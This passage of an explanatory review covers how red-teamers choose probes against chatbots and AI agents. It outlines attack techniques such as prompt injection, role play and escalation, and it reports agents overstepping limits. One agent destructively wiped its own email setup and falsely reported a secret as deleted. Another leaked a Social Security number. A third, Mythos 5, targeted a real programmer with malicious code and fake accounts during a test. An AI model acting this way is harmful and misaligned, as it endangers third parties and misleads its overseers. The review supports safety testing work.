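Among these five targets, the risk area named in the brief affected the success rate almost as much as the model under attack did. Feffer and colleagues estimated that a typical change of risk area (one standard deviation) multiplies the odds of success (successes per failure) by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. Those changes would raise a 17% success rate to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively.

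This holds only because the five targets were about equally easy to break. When the researchers added a much better defended frontier model, the figure for a change of target rose from 1.31 to about 5.7. Estimates from three risk areas and five models are rough in any case. The four properties in the table account for about 6% of the variation in outcomes by one common measure, and adding risk area, original brief and target model raises that only to about 10%. The rest presumably depends on the particular prompt and on chance.

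The results for examples, definitions and length are weaker evidence than those for specificity. The researchers assigned each brief a risk area and a level of specificity, but they only observed the other three properties in the briefs they had. Only two of the five original briefs, Anthropic's and the UK institute's, contained examples. Every brief counted as having examples was therefore based on one of those two, and anything else the two have in common could explain the higher rate. Only Meta's and the UK institute's original briefs defined harm, and the comparison for definitions is also less reliable because some rewritten versions that the researchers counted as having no definition do contain one.

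They repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, and the effects of specificity and length held up. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for which original brief each version came from, but were significant without that adjustment, as one would expect if these effects are hard to separate from those of the original brief. Length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, had no detectable effect on the frontier model when they analysed that target alone. One judge model scored every reply, so a different judge could have produced different rates throughout.

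#### Would people respond in the same way?

The biggest limit is that a model stood in for human attackers. Some of its first-draft attacks are odd in ways a person's would not be. Given a brief about copyright, the model proposed extracting the first page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain. When another copyright brief warned against blunt wording such as "pirate this", the model came up with a poem about a pirate who steals a book. A human tester would understand what the organisers wanted, and could also ask them a question, get bored, or ignore the brief because she knew better. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations should encourage studies with people but cannot replace them.

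They compare their results to the framing effect, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people choose differently when the same problem is worded differently. The comparison is loose, because briefs about self-harm and copyright set different tasks, so we would expect them to lead to different attacks.

The attacks themselves may be more useful than the success rates for seeing where testers look. In one pair of attacks, the harm (self-harm), the level of specificity and the target were the same, and only the original brief differed. In the attack based on Gray Swan's security brief, the target plays a forum moderator who uses a monitoring tool to search for distressed members. In the one based on Anthropic's conversational brief, the target plays a therapist with a client in crisis. Both approaches are reasonable, and they would find different problems. A success rate doesn't capture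 that difference, and it can rise because an attacker has found one weak spot and sent a hundred variations of the same prompt.

### Two briefs for the travel agent

Suppose the travel company from the earlier example hires two testers and gives them two days each with the booking agent, but different briefs.

The first brief is narrow: "Get the agent to make an unauthorised payment by planting text in an email or on a web page. A payment is unauthorised if it takes the total over the customer's limit." It comes with a worked example, a fake invoice from an airline. The second is open: "Find anything the agent does that a customer would regret. Use your judgement."

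The tester with the narrow brief will probably spend most of her time on fake invoices. She will miss the €38 "arrival guarantee", because the total stays under €900. She will also miss the passport number, because no money moves, and the sudden rise in the fare, because no attacker planted it. The non-refundable ticket and the agent that refuses to pay a genuine city tax are out of scope too. She may see some of these happen and have no reason to investigate. The €38 would have counted if one phrase in the company's definition had been "a payment the customer did not ask for".

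The tester with the open brief can report the €38, the fare, the ticket and the city tax. But the word "customer" excludes harm to anyone else, such as the hotels if the agent reserves rooms at four and cancels three at the last minute to the customer's satisfaction. She could also easily overlook the passport number, although any customer would regret losing it. If she imagines an annoyed traveller reading the agent's summary, she may never check what the agent typed into a form.

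A tester who is trying to cover everything in two days is also likely to miss rare failures. Suppose the agent pays a certain fake invoice once in every 50 runs. She might try that invoice only twice, which gives her about a 4% chance of seeing the failure. Trying it 100 times would give her about an 87% chance of seeing it at least once.

The open brief doesn't even guarantee a wide search. With no list to work through, the tester has to rely on her own sense of what is promising, and she may well start with the inbox, as the tester in the earlier example did.

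## How testers choose the next probe

Testers revise their sense of which probes are promising after each response from the system. They guess what might make it fail, try that, read the reply, and then adjust the probe or abandon it. Both hobbyists and salaried testers describe some version of this loop.

A single refusal rules out very few of a tester's possible next probes. Suppose a shop has told its chatbot to keep a staff discount code secret, and the chatbot refuses when a tester asks for it. The refusal may have been chance, since replies vary between tries. A filter may have caught the word "discount", or the model may recognise any request for the code, however she words it. She can resend the same message to check for chance, or use a synonym to check whether the word mattered. If neither works, she could hide the request inside another task, or drop the code and test whether the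 chatbot will promise a refund it shouldn't.

### Trial and error

Inie and colleagues give the fullest account of how testers choose their next probe. One of their interviewees starts with a question such as "would it do this?" and falls into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error". He can get trapped for an hour or two in something he never meant to try. Another reads the output for problems, then works out which changes to his instructions might fix each one.

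A definite goal makes it easier to think of what to try. One interviewee said ideas came to him easily once somebody gave him one. Testers can also change their goal in response to the model's replies. A man who couldn't get a fight scene between two fictional characters asked instead for a story in which they discussed their feelings. The result included manly hugs, and he preferred it to the fight he had wanted. That outcome can satisfy a hobbyist, but a tester paid to elicit violent content would have nothing to report.

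Inie and colleagues compare this way of working to "reflection-in-action", Donald Schön's term for how professionals work out what they are doing while they do it. In Schön's account, a professional can use a single action to explore a situation, try to achieve something and test a hypothesis. The tester who swaps in a synonym for "discount" is doing all three, since she might find something odd, might get the code, and will learn a little about whether the word mattered.

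Salaried testers make some of their choices before they start probing. One participant in *Organization Matters* starts the day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats. He then meets his team to design test plans and sets up the testing environment before they simulate attacks and watch how the system responds.

A few testers use a grid instead of guessing. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees described listing 10 to 20 kinds of attack along one side of a spreadsheet and sensitive attributes, such as race, gender, age and body type, along the other. The tester then tries every combination, including those that look unpromising, so 15 attacks and seven attributes require 105 probes. This protects against a tester's blind spots within the listed categories, but it takes many dull hours.

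Most interviewees kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's outputs, though many thought they should. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess". Testers who work this way will sometimes repeat a failed probe without realising it and will struggle to say afterwards what they ruled out.

Replies can also be hard to interpret. If the shop's chatbot produces a code, the tester may not know whether it is real or invented. Some interviewees avoided this by running a model with hidden instructions they had written themselves, so they knew the secret and could check whether an attack had extracted it.

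Nobody described a firm rule for stopping. Most interviewees other than the professionals estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. Inie and colleagues call many of these attacks "wicked problems", a term from planning theory for problems with no clear stopping rule. They say that attackers stop when the output is "good enough".

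That explains when people stop after a success, but it explains little about when they give up. The nearest thing to a rule for giving up concerns a single conversation. One man said that once a model has put werewolves in a story, "There's no hope," and he has to undo its replies until the werewolves are gone. The interview guide, printed in Inie and colleagues' preprint, included a question about what people do when an input doesn't work. But the researchers organised their findings by technique, so readers learn much more about which techniques testers know than about which one they try after a particular refusal.

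### Five features of the activity

In Inie and colleagues' grounded theory, red-teaming has five defining features, two of which are that it is *limit-seeking* and *non-malicious*. It is limit-seeking because people try to make a model do what its creators did not want. The interviewees described their work as non-malicious, but the researchers acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes.

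It is also *manual*, meaning that people write the attacks themselves. This feature partly reflects the study's design, since the researchers say they were interested in manual work. It is the most outdated feature, now that language models write many attacks.

Even red-teamers who don't belong to a team work collectively, taking each other's prompts, changing them and posting the results. One interviewee thought the whole scene consisted of perhaps a dozen active people on Twitter and compared it to improvised theatre, where everyone keeps playing with the same idea. Professionals also drew on this group. A member of a company red team said that his colleagues had started from an academic framework, then "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. When so few people supply the ideas, many testers will have the same habits, and an unfashionable attack may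 go untried for a long time.

The last feature is an *alchemist mindset*, which means mixing things together without knowing why they work. One interviewee, who liked to call prompts "spells", argued that the joke kept him from believing his own hype about the models. That is a sensible precaution when nobody can see inside the system. But a tester who doesn't ask why an attack worked has little basis for predicting what else will work, and the blue team has little information for fixing more than the exact wording.

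### Twelve strategies and 35 techniques

Inie and colleagues sort what their interviewees did into five families, which contain 12 strategies and 35 listed techniques.

| Family | Strategies | Techniques listed | What the tester changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding; prompt injection; style | 15 | The form of the request, such as its tone, or whether it is in English or in code |
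| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation; Socratic questioning | 5 | The argument, much as one might work on a reluctant person |
| Possible worlds | Emulation; world building | 3 | The setting, so that different rules seem to apply |
| Fictionalizing | Switching genres; re-storying; role play | 7 | The genre, plot or characters |
| Stratagems | Scattershot; meta-prompting | 5 | The procedure, by trying again, starting afresh or asking the model for ideas |

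Prompt injection means adding text that overrides the developer's instructions. In Socratic questioning, the tester plays a naive person and hints at a social group without using slurs, to see whether the model supplies the prejudice. Re-storying means continuing a story the model is already telling but redirecting it towards a new end.

The total of 35 counts stop sequences (text that makes a model treat the user's input as finished) twice, under encoding and under prompt injection, so there are 34 different techniques. The preprint's table also had a "surprise attack", which the journal version drops. These differences are small, but they show that the total depends on how the researchers group techniques. For example, poetry and games count as separate techniques, while every invented character without a well-known name falls under "personas". Inie and colleagues don't claim that the list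 is complete.

They also observe that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. Particular wordings of prompt injection were failing by the winter of 2022–23, when one interviewee suggested that the classic form might have lasted only from early to late 2022. But the strategy still worked in Dziemian and colleagues' 2026 contest, where instructions planted in material the agents read succeeded at least occasionally against all 13 models. A tester choosing her next probe would therefore do better to remember the general approach than to save a favourite prompt.

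The table lists moves but not how testers choose between them. The time each move takes probably affects the choice. Asking for another reply takes one click, while inventing a world with its own ethics can take an hour, so a sensible tester would try the click first. But the results of repeated tries are easy to misread. One interviewee complained that people who get a toxic reply 12 times in 100 tries say that "the model is 12% toxic". That rate applies only to the prompt they tested, and the next prompt might produce a toxic reply every time or never.

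Interviewees' metaphors may also influence their choices. Most often they described the model as a fortress, with walls to get round and guards to bypass. One described a landscape in which he tried not to get stuck on a "local maximum", a hilltop that is higher than its surroundings but not the highest. A tester who pictures a fortress might look for a single gap, while one who pictures a landscape might keep making small changes and watch for improvement. Inie and colleagues cite research showing that metaphors can affect people's reasoning without their noticing, but did not test whether these metaphors did.

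### Exploring a space or detecting bad content

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 researchers who build red-teaming datasets. Twenty treated red-teaming as exploration, and two treated it as detecting bad content.

The explorers' difficulty is that a prompt can be any combination of text, which is why one called red-teaming "a very hard exploration problem." Explorers judge their work by its attack success rate and by coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible prompts they have explored. Four participants said coverage also needs diversity, since a thousand prompts that differ by a few words cover almost nothing new. Another worried about efficiency because each query to a commercial model costs money.

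One of the two detectors defined bad output as replies that contradicted each other, and the other defined it as hate speech. Researchers could then compare the results with labels fixed in advance, using measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are truly bad with the share of bad items that were flagged.

An explorer who gets a shop's chatbot to reveal a secret code then has to decide whether to try variations of the same prompt, which will raise her success rate, or look for a different kind of failure, which may lower it. A detector has to decide beforehand what counts as a leak, including whether a code with one wrong digit does. This makes her more consistent, but she won't be looking for other failures, such as an unauthorised refund.

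Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the split to testers' training. They trace exploration to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and detection to natural language processing, which has a long tradition of classifying text. Their list of participants fits this explanation poorly. Only four people gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their expertise, while 14 gave language models or language processing, so most of the explorers must have had other backgrounds. At least three of the explorers listed language processing.

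The projects may explain more than the researchers' training does. A researcher studying contradictions needs a definition of contradiction. The one who studied hate speech had collected forum posts by users trying to "tame" a chatbot, so the attacks already existed and only had to be sorted. Training could still matter by shaping which work researchers like. One participant with a machine-learning background disliked studies that were "all about rewriting prompts" because he felt they contributed little technically. Someone who feels that way will probably automate the rewriting and read fewer replies.

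#### One message at a time

Three participants worked on longer conversations, including both detectors. The third was one of the 20 people who described a vast space to explore, and the other 19 used only single-message prompts.

If a tester has ten plausible things to say at each turn, there are 100,000 possible five-turn conversations. Each reply also changes what would make sense next, so she can't write the whole conversation in advance for another researcher to reuse.

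Some failures appear only over the course of a conversation. Inie and colleagues' interviewees knew this from practice, and one of their techniques, escalation, depends on it. A man who wanted a model to propose turning the whole world into paper clips would begin by asking how he could own more of them, then keep asking for larger quantities. The model usually didn't propose the extreme plan until he had worked up to it, and no single message from that exchange would reproduce the result. Dataset builders have a good reason to prefer single messages, because they need prompts that others can run again. As a result, a model can do well on their tests and still fail when a user politely persists for ten minutes.

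Testers can also easily neglect language. One participant asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. In English, the model replied sarcastically that his sight was doomed, but in Chinese it told him not to worry and to carry on. Another participant found that mixing languages within a sentence was a good way to test a model that was safe in any one of them. Testers who speak only English could try this with translation software, but they might not think to do so, and they might not notice when a reply was rude.

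### Insiders, published attacks and imagined users

Colleagues and managers also influence what testers inside companies probe next. *Organization Matters* reports a claim that testers who know how developers trained a model drift towards looking for bugs in that training and become less creative. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on the opinion of one university researcher describing company staff, and the study did not compare insiders with outsiders.

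Other interviews make it more plausible. Several organisations in the study did not separate the red team from the blue team. On one app, each team member took an area to attack that day, and the team then worked out where and how to fix what they had found. People who have to fix the failures they find might come to prefer ones they know how to fix, though no participant said so.

Inside knowledge also makes some attacks possible. Another researcher in the study generated attack prompts with algorithms that use access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders to a closed model don't have. So insiders could find more failures than outsiders while looking in fewer places. A company could check this by telling only half of its testers how it trained the model and comparing where the two groups looked.

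The manager who told testers to avoid strategies documented online was trying to prevent a different kind of narrowness, though this too rests on one participant's account. Techniques go out of date sooner than strategies, so it would be better to advise testers to reword a published prompt before abandoning the strategy behind it.

Testers also choose probes by imagining who will use the system. Few participants in *Organization Matters* drew on research about real users. One said he tried to take the user's perspective when he asked questions. When the interviewers asked participants whom they were trying to protect, one named people who easily believe others, another named teenagers, and a third said "only consumers" of the company's platform. A tester who pictures a gullible adult will probably look for misinformation, and one who pictures a teenager for harm to mental health. Both are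 worth doing, but testers who rely on imagined users can miss problems that they don't think of themselves.

In one of the study's examples, real users revealed a problem that apparently neither a psychologist nor a tester playing a patient had predicted. A team building a therapy chatbot used standard questionnaires contributed by the psychologists advising it. The questionnaires worked in clinics, but people who received them from a chatbot were often confused or dissatisfied, and long ones made some users anxious, so the team shortened them.

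Another participant described a survey which found that an older person who gets false information from such a system once is unlikely to trust it again. This makes a rare error more serious and justifies running an ordinary question many times. The same participant's company also brought real users into its red team, but it chose especially aggressive ones to act as attackers. Testers can learn from their attempts what hostile people do, but very little about how a worried pensioner might phrase a question.

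### How human security testers search

People who test ordinary software for security holes also have to choose what to try next, and researchers have studied them for longer. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed 12 professionals in Central Europe with an average of nine years' experience. These testers' next step depends heavily on the type of job. In a vulnerability assessment, which takes two to four days, they list every machine they can reach and check it against databases of known weaknesses, mostly with automated tools. In a penetration test, which takes five to ten days, they try to break one target thoroughly, mostly by hand. Two interviewees called penetration tests "catalog-based" because the narrow scope lets them follow a set structure.

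The interviewees also said that skills from their jobs helped them in capture-the-flag contests, and vice versa, though specialists in industrial control systems found the contests shallow. In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), Happe and Cito take this exchange of skills as a sign that penetration testing often comes down to matching patterns. More than 90% of the world's thousand largest companies use the same Microsoft software, Active Directory, to manage who can log in, so a tester will see the same mistakes repeatedly. Happe and Cito acknowledge that few researchers have studied how testers make decisions, and they also draw on one author's 13 years as a penetration tester. Their description is therefore well informed, but nobody has measured how much of the work is pattern-matching.

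Hypotheses matter more in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2020), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, studied 16 reverse engineers and divided their work into three phases. The engineers get an overview of the program, scan its parts for anything relevant, and then run focused experiments to check specific ideas. Experience plays a large but different role in each phase.

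Security researchers have also treated choosing a target as a separate step. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* takes a process that Votipka and others had drawn from interviews and adds a stage for deliberately selecting software. The hobbyist who gets caught up for two hours in something he never meant to try doesn't choose his target this way.

Studies of both security testers and AI red-teamers support some of the similarities between them. Both groups build up a stock of known attacks and reuse them, learn from their peers online, and practise on games with a fixed goal. Happe and Cito's interviewees all felt they had to keep learning and relied mainly on Twitter, as did Inie and colleagues' professional red-teamers.

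The evidence that red-teamers choose probes by testing hypotheses is weaker. Inie and colleagues borrow the idea from Schön to interpret what people told them, and it fits some of the quotations. But they did not observe red-teamers moving from an overview to focused experiments, and the trance of trial and error sounds rather different from testing hypotheses.

Familiar patterns may be a less reliable guide to a language model than to a company network. An attack that works on a badly configured server will usually work again until somebody changes the configuration, but a chatbot can refuse a request and then grant it a minute later, and its developer may replace it the following week. Inie and colleagues' interviewees saw attacks stop working from week to week while the interviews were going on. This makes it harder to learn from experience, since a tester can't always tell whether an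 attempt failed because of a bad idea or by chance. However, developers train their models in similar ways on similar text, so models may share weaknesses much as companies share Active Directory, in which case broad patterns would be the ones worth learning.

### Does intuition find more failures?

Experienced testers often say they can tell what will work. Inie and colleagues interviewed one who attributed his skill to "snap judgments about what techniques will work", and they consider intuition essential to red-teaming.

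This evidence calls for caution for two reasons. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to ask people to imagine a toolbox, then add, "Maybe none of the tools work. What intuitions might you use?" Some interviewees may have talked about intuition because the interviewer had already mentioned it. Getting a model to misbehave was also so easy in early 2023 that success doesn't distinguish skilled testers from persistent ones or prove that they used intuition. Asked whether any model would misbehave eventually, one interviewee couldn't think of a time when his side had failed.

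In a 2019 talk, Votipka described interviews with 25 software testers and white-hat hackers. The two groups used similar processes but got different results, mostly because the breadth of their experience differed. This suggests a tester's ideas depend more on what she has seen than on any special method. It leaves open whether the group with broader experience found more problems or just different ones.

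The 92-person jailbreaking study mentioned earlier doesn't settle this. Participants rated their own knowledge, so the ratings may reflect confidence as much as skill, and success at set tasks doesn't show who would find an unexpected failure. *Organization Matters* also cites work by Dominique and colleagues in which prompt templates improved the performance of non-experts, so at least some of what experts know can be written down for others to use.

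Giving testers a persona is another way to widen the search, as the tool in *PersonaTeaming* does. Participants in that study always worked by hand first and had three times as long with the tool, so practice and extra time could explain part of any improvement. The interview studies offer little evidence about the effect of testers' own identities. *Organization Matters* and Inie and colleagues' study both include so few women that a comparison by gender would mostly reflect individual differences.

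The claim about snap judgments would be simple to test. Researchers could show experts and novices 100 prompts, ten of which are known to work on a particular model, and give them a few seconds to pick the 20 most promising. Random guessing would find two of the ten on average. If experts found eight and novices three, the experts would know something, even if they couldn't explain it. Researchers should also test a crude rule, such as picking the longest prompts, because if it did as well as the experts, there would be little reason to hire specialists for their intuition.

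Good predictions wouldn't prove that experts find more distinct failures, since experts might use their skill to find the same kind repeatedly. To test this, researchers would have to give experts and novices the same system, brief and amount of time, record every attempt, and have judges merge duplicate failures without knowing who found them. If each group finds 12 distinct failures and only three appear on both lists, the groups have found mostly different failures, and a company would be wise to hire some of each. If the experts find 18 and the novices find eight, six of which the experts also found, the experts have found more and the novices have added only two. The comparison should also include an automated attacker, because it is a cheaper alternative to both groups.

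Neither result would show how many failures both groups missed. Researchers could estimate the total from the overlap between the two lists, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If experts and novices each found 12 failures and three were on both lists, the experts found a quarter of the novices' failures. That suggests they found roughly a quarter of all failures, which puts the total at about 12 × 12 ÷ 3 = 48. The true number is probably higher, because some failures are much easier to find than others and the easy ones tend to appear on both lists. Researchers could instead train a model to have 20 known faults and count how many each group finds, though planted faults may not resemble natural ones.

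Research on reverse engineering offers a model for studying how testers choose the next probe. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues gave the same two unfamiliar programs to 39 novices and 33 experts and recorded about 272 hours of their work to compare their strategies. One idea is that experts read no faster than anyone else but waste less time on parts that don't matter.

For red-teamers, the equivalent skill would be dropping dead ends early without dropping good leads. A log shows only that a tester gave up, not what she would have found if she had continued. To measure the skill, the researchers would have to follow the abandoned leads themselves, for instance by running each discarded probe another 50 times. In the travel-agent example, after three runs the tester dropped the email that had nearly extracted a passport number. If it had succeeded in five of the next 50 runs, the company would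 have missed its most serious finding because she moved on.

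## Where to probe in a long agent run

Someone testing a chatbot could resend a message 50 times in a morning, but the travel-agent tester would have needed most of her two days for 50 more runs of the email that nearly drew out a passport number. If she needs 15 minutes to set up, run and read one trajectory, 50 of them take twelve and a half of her sixteen hours.

Besides the wording of a probe, a red-teamer testing an agent chooses where and at which step it enters, which tool it affects, how long to let the run continue, and which parts of the log to read.

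The entry point is the channel through which a probe reaches the agent, such as an email, a hotel page or the customer's own request. Whatever the entry point, the moment of the probe affects which options the agent has left. If the fare jumps before the agent has booked anything, it can look for another flight, but once it has paid for a non-refundable hotel, it must either break the €900 limit or waste the hotel money. The tool affects how much damage is possible, since an agent misled in its browser might fill in a form, while one misled at the payment step might send money to a stranger.

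An agent that ignores a planted email at step 3 may still use an address from it at step 14, so a tester who stops the run early to save time could miss this. A finished run leaves a long log of web pages, tool calls and the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). When the agent stopped before sending the passport form, it might have recognised a trap, or the page might have timed out. The tester would need to read the right part of the log to know which, and a timeout would have been a good reason to try again.

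### The arithmetic of a two-day test

If a booking takes an agent 20 steps, and at each one the tester can plant text, change a fact such as a price, or make a tool fail, she has 60 possible single interventions. Some failures will need two interventions, such as a fake invoice that the agent pays only if the airline's real payment page has already timed out. There are 190 ways to choose two different steps and nine ways to combine the interventions at them, which makes 1,710 pairs, and the same calculation for three steps gives 30,780 triples.

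At 15 minutes a run, she could do 64 runs in two eight-hour days. Trying each single intervention once would take 60 of them, before she tested any pairs.

One try is not enough, because agents don't behave the same way each time. If an intervention causes a failure in 10% of runs, the chance of missing it in *n* runs is 0.9 to the power *n*. This first drops below 10% at *n* = 22, so a red-teamer needs 22 runs for at least a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

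| Interventions in a run | Possibilities | Runs, at 22 repeats each | Eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60 | 1,320 | 41 |
| Two | 1,710 | 37,620 | 1,176 |
| Three | 30,780 | 677,160 | 21,161 |

By that standard, her 64 runs cover fewer than three interventions, so she has to choose between trying many interventions and repeating a few. Suppose six of the 60 interventions can each cause a failure in 10% of runs, and she doesn't know which six. If she tries all 60 once, she has about a 47% chance of seeing at least one failure. If she picks three at random and runs each 21 times, her chance falls to about 25%, because she will probably have picked three harmless ones.

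Spreading out works better in this case, but it can leave her with one sighting and four runs to reproduce it. If the failure occurs in 10% of runs, she has only a 34% chance of seeing it again in those four, so she may well end up with another failure that she recorded but couldn't reproduce, like the passport form.

The comparison changes if she has a good hunch and can name even one of the six bad interventions. Repeating it 21 times gives her an 89% chance of seeing the failure and leaves her 43 runs. This is why it would be so useful to know how experienced testers pick a step.

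Any tester would skip many of the 60 interventions because they are pointless, like changing a hotel's price while the agent is reading email. But the agent won't always take the same 20 steps. If it opens the doctored hotel page in only half of its runs, a failure that occurs in 10% of those runs shows up in 5% of all runs, and she needs 45 repeats instead of 22.

She could also have software run many copies of the agent at once overnight, so she wouldn't have to wait for each run, but she would still have to read the logs. At five minutes a log, the 1,320 runs for single interventions would take her 110 hours.

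### What testers of agents have written down

The interview studies contain almost nothing about how testers make these choices. Most of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' participants worked on single messages. In *Organization Matters*, 12 of the 15 people in the formal study worked mainly with text models, and eight tested image models. One participant comes closer to agent testing. She works on an app for trying on make-up and clothes virtually, and her team simulates weak network connections and crowds of users flooding the system with commands. She changes the conditions as well as the request, like a tester who makes the airline's payment page time out. The study does not describe how she decides when to do this.

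The rest of the evidence comes from accounts that people wrote after testing agents. They wrote mainly to report how the agents behaved, so they mention their own choices in passing. It helps to check who picked the branch points in each account and whether anyone recorded why.

#### Twenty researchers and six live agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in early 2026 in which 20 AI researchers spent two weeks testing six AI agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI assistants, and had their own email accounts, file storage and a chat server. Each had an owner who controlled its settings. Participants were invited to probe, stress-test or "break" the agents however they liked. The organisers wanted to show that serious failures exist, which takes only one example, and did not try to estimate how often they happen.

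The testers chose their own branch points, sometimes based on what the agent had just done. A researcher named Natalie asked Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed but then disclosed that a secret existed, so Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password.

Ash had no tool for deleting email, because nobody had finished setting one up. She kept pressing, and Ash proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved the reset twice. Ash wiped its local email setup, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

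The case report says the objective was to explore how an agent handles a secret from someone other than its owner, and it explains what led Natalie to ask for the deletion. It says less about why she kept pressing after the agent had run out of ordinary options, which is the decision that produced the failure. The missing tool that turned an awkward request into a destructive one was unplanned. A tester with a list of 60 interventions might not have thought to include a missing tool.

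The case also shows that what a tester finds depends on when they stop. A tester who stopped at Ash's report would have recorded a successful deletion, but checking the mailbox revealed that the report was false. A day later, the owner asked Ash to write a post about the previous day, and Ash made the secret's existence public by publishing a long account on a social network for AI agents.

Something similar happened in a more planned test, in which the researchers set up an agent called Jarvis for a fictional owner and put a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a researcher called Aditya, posing as someone with a deadline, asked for a list of recent emails and then for their contents, Jarvis disclosed the number along with everything else. Its first list had six emails.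 When Aditya asked it to check again, it returned 18 conversations, including one that contained another person's secret.

In this case the objective nearly explains the entry point, because the researchers wanted to know whether an agent protects sensitive details that nobody has marked as secret. The account describes the invented deadline and the request to check again, but not how Aditya came up with them.

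Shapira and colleagues have published the full log of the chat conversations, which records what the testers typed and in what order, but not what they considered and rejected. An interviewer could show Natalie and Aditya the log and ask them about particular messages.

The experiment is less informative about long unattended runs. Humans initiated most of the agents' actions, and the scheduling features meant to let the agents work alone often failed. Most of the branch points were therefore turns in a conversation, as with a chatbot, although these agents could also delete things.

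#### Contests fix the place in advance

Public contests produce far more attempts but give contestants much less choice. Dziemian and colleagues fixed both the place of the attack and the target action, so the 271,588 attempts in their contest reveal a lot about how people word attacks but very little about where they would have chosen to probe.

In an earlier contest on agents, Zou and colleagues (2025) also decided much for the contestants in advance. Feffer and colleagues cite the contest's instructions as an example of a brief that names one area of risk and divides it into subcategories. Contestants who work from such a list start with someone else's view of what could go wrong.

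Fixing the place to attack lets hundreds of people try the same step, so they can find a failure that occurs once in a thousand attempts, which a lone tester with 64 runs almost certainly won't. It also lets organisers compare models fairly. But a contest entry contains only the attack text and its result, so organisers won't know why a contestant wrote it unless they ask for an explanation. To learn how people choose which step to attack, a researcher would do better to interview the organisers, who decided that the marketing email in the inbox was a promising place.

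### Replaying an incident from a branch point

A tester who has seen something go wrong can return to the step just before it, change one thing and let the agent continue. The most detailed published example began with an accident.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated company networks. It did 122 runs with seven models, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Nine of the ten involved Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic releases only to selected organisations. In the worst run, Mythos 5 left the simulated network and targeted a real programmer who maintained a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it. AISI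 (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether it would have stopped with better information.

In a long run, an agent eventually produces more text than its model can take in at once, so the software routinely has the model replace the older part of the log with a summary, a process called compaction. The researchers took the run to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, produced a summary there and edited it. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, or that the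 agent was on the real internet.

The researchers ran 225 replays, 25 each with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 16 additions. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns. Another AI model wrote realistic replies to the agent's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the researchers asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it kept attacking, including in all 25 replays with 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

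Those three replays show why repeats matter. If the true rate is 12%, a tester who tried the warning once would have an 88% chance of concluding that it worked.

#### Who chose the step?

The researchers picked this run because it contained the most severe behaviour. They edited the summary to test the effect of one piece of information while keeping everything else realistic. They say less about why they chose the moment, which they describe only as coming before a key event.

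Information that failed to stop the attack when Mythos 5 was ready to submit the code might have prevented it if the agent had read it before choosing a target. By the time it was ready to submit, the agent had already searched GitHub, settled on a target and prepared an attack. In some replays, Järviniemi and colleagues asked it about the maintainer after every turn, and as the task went on it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. To test whether the timing matters, someone would have to repeat the experiment from the step where the agent first searched for a project.

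The starting point also affects what a rate means. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions of any kind in nine of 43 complete runs by Mythos 5, or 21%. In replays that began just before one attack, the model went ahead with it every time. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, in the Business Standard, reports that Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript led to the GitHub attack in 83% of cases, against 0% to 13% for three other models. These figures are compatible because a replay measures how often a failure follows once an agent has reached a certain point. How often the agent reaches that point has to be measured separately.

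Anyone with the transcript can check a choice of branch point. After a different set of incidents, Anthropic also changed a transcript to make it clearer that the agent was not in a simulation. It found that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, and it published the transcript. Outsiders can now replay that run from another step, though few can do so with Mythos 5 itself.

A weakness of the method is that researchers have to fake the rest of the world from the branch point on, and some agents notice. AISI's researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their main comparison of replays for this reason. In 89% of runs in a related test, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. An agent that suspects a simulation may behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake, or better because it thinks someone may be checking on it.

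To replay the travel agent's run, the tester could save the state of the inbox, the web pages and the agent's context just after the agent reads the eleventh email, then let it run from there only as far as the passport form. If that took three minutes, 50 replays would take two and a half hours instead of twelve and a half. She could then change one fact, for instance by adding a note that the hotel already has the customer's passport number, and see whether the agent still fills in the form. If the agent sent the form in half the replays but read the email in only one ordinary run out of ten, it would give away the passport numbers of about 5% of customers who received the email.

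#### Starting late and stopping late

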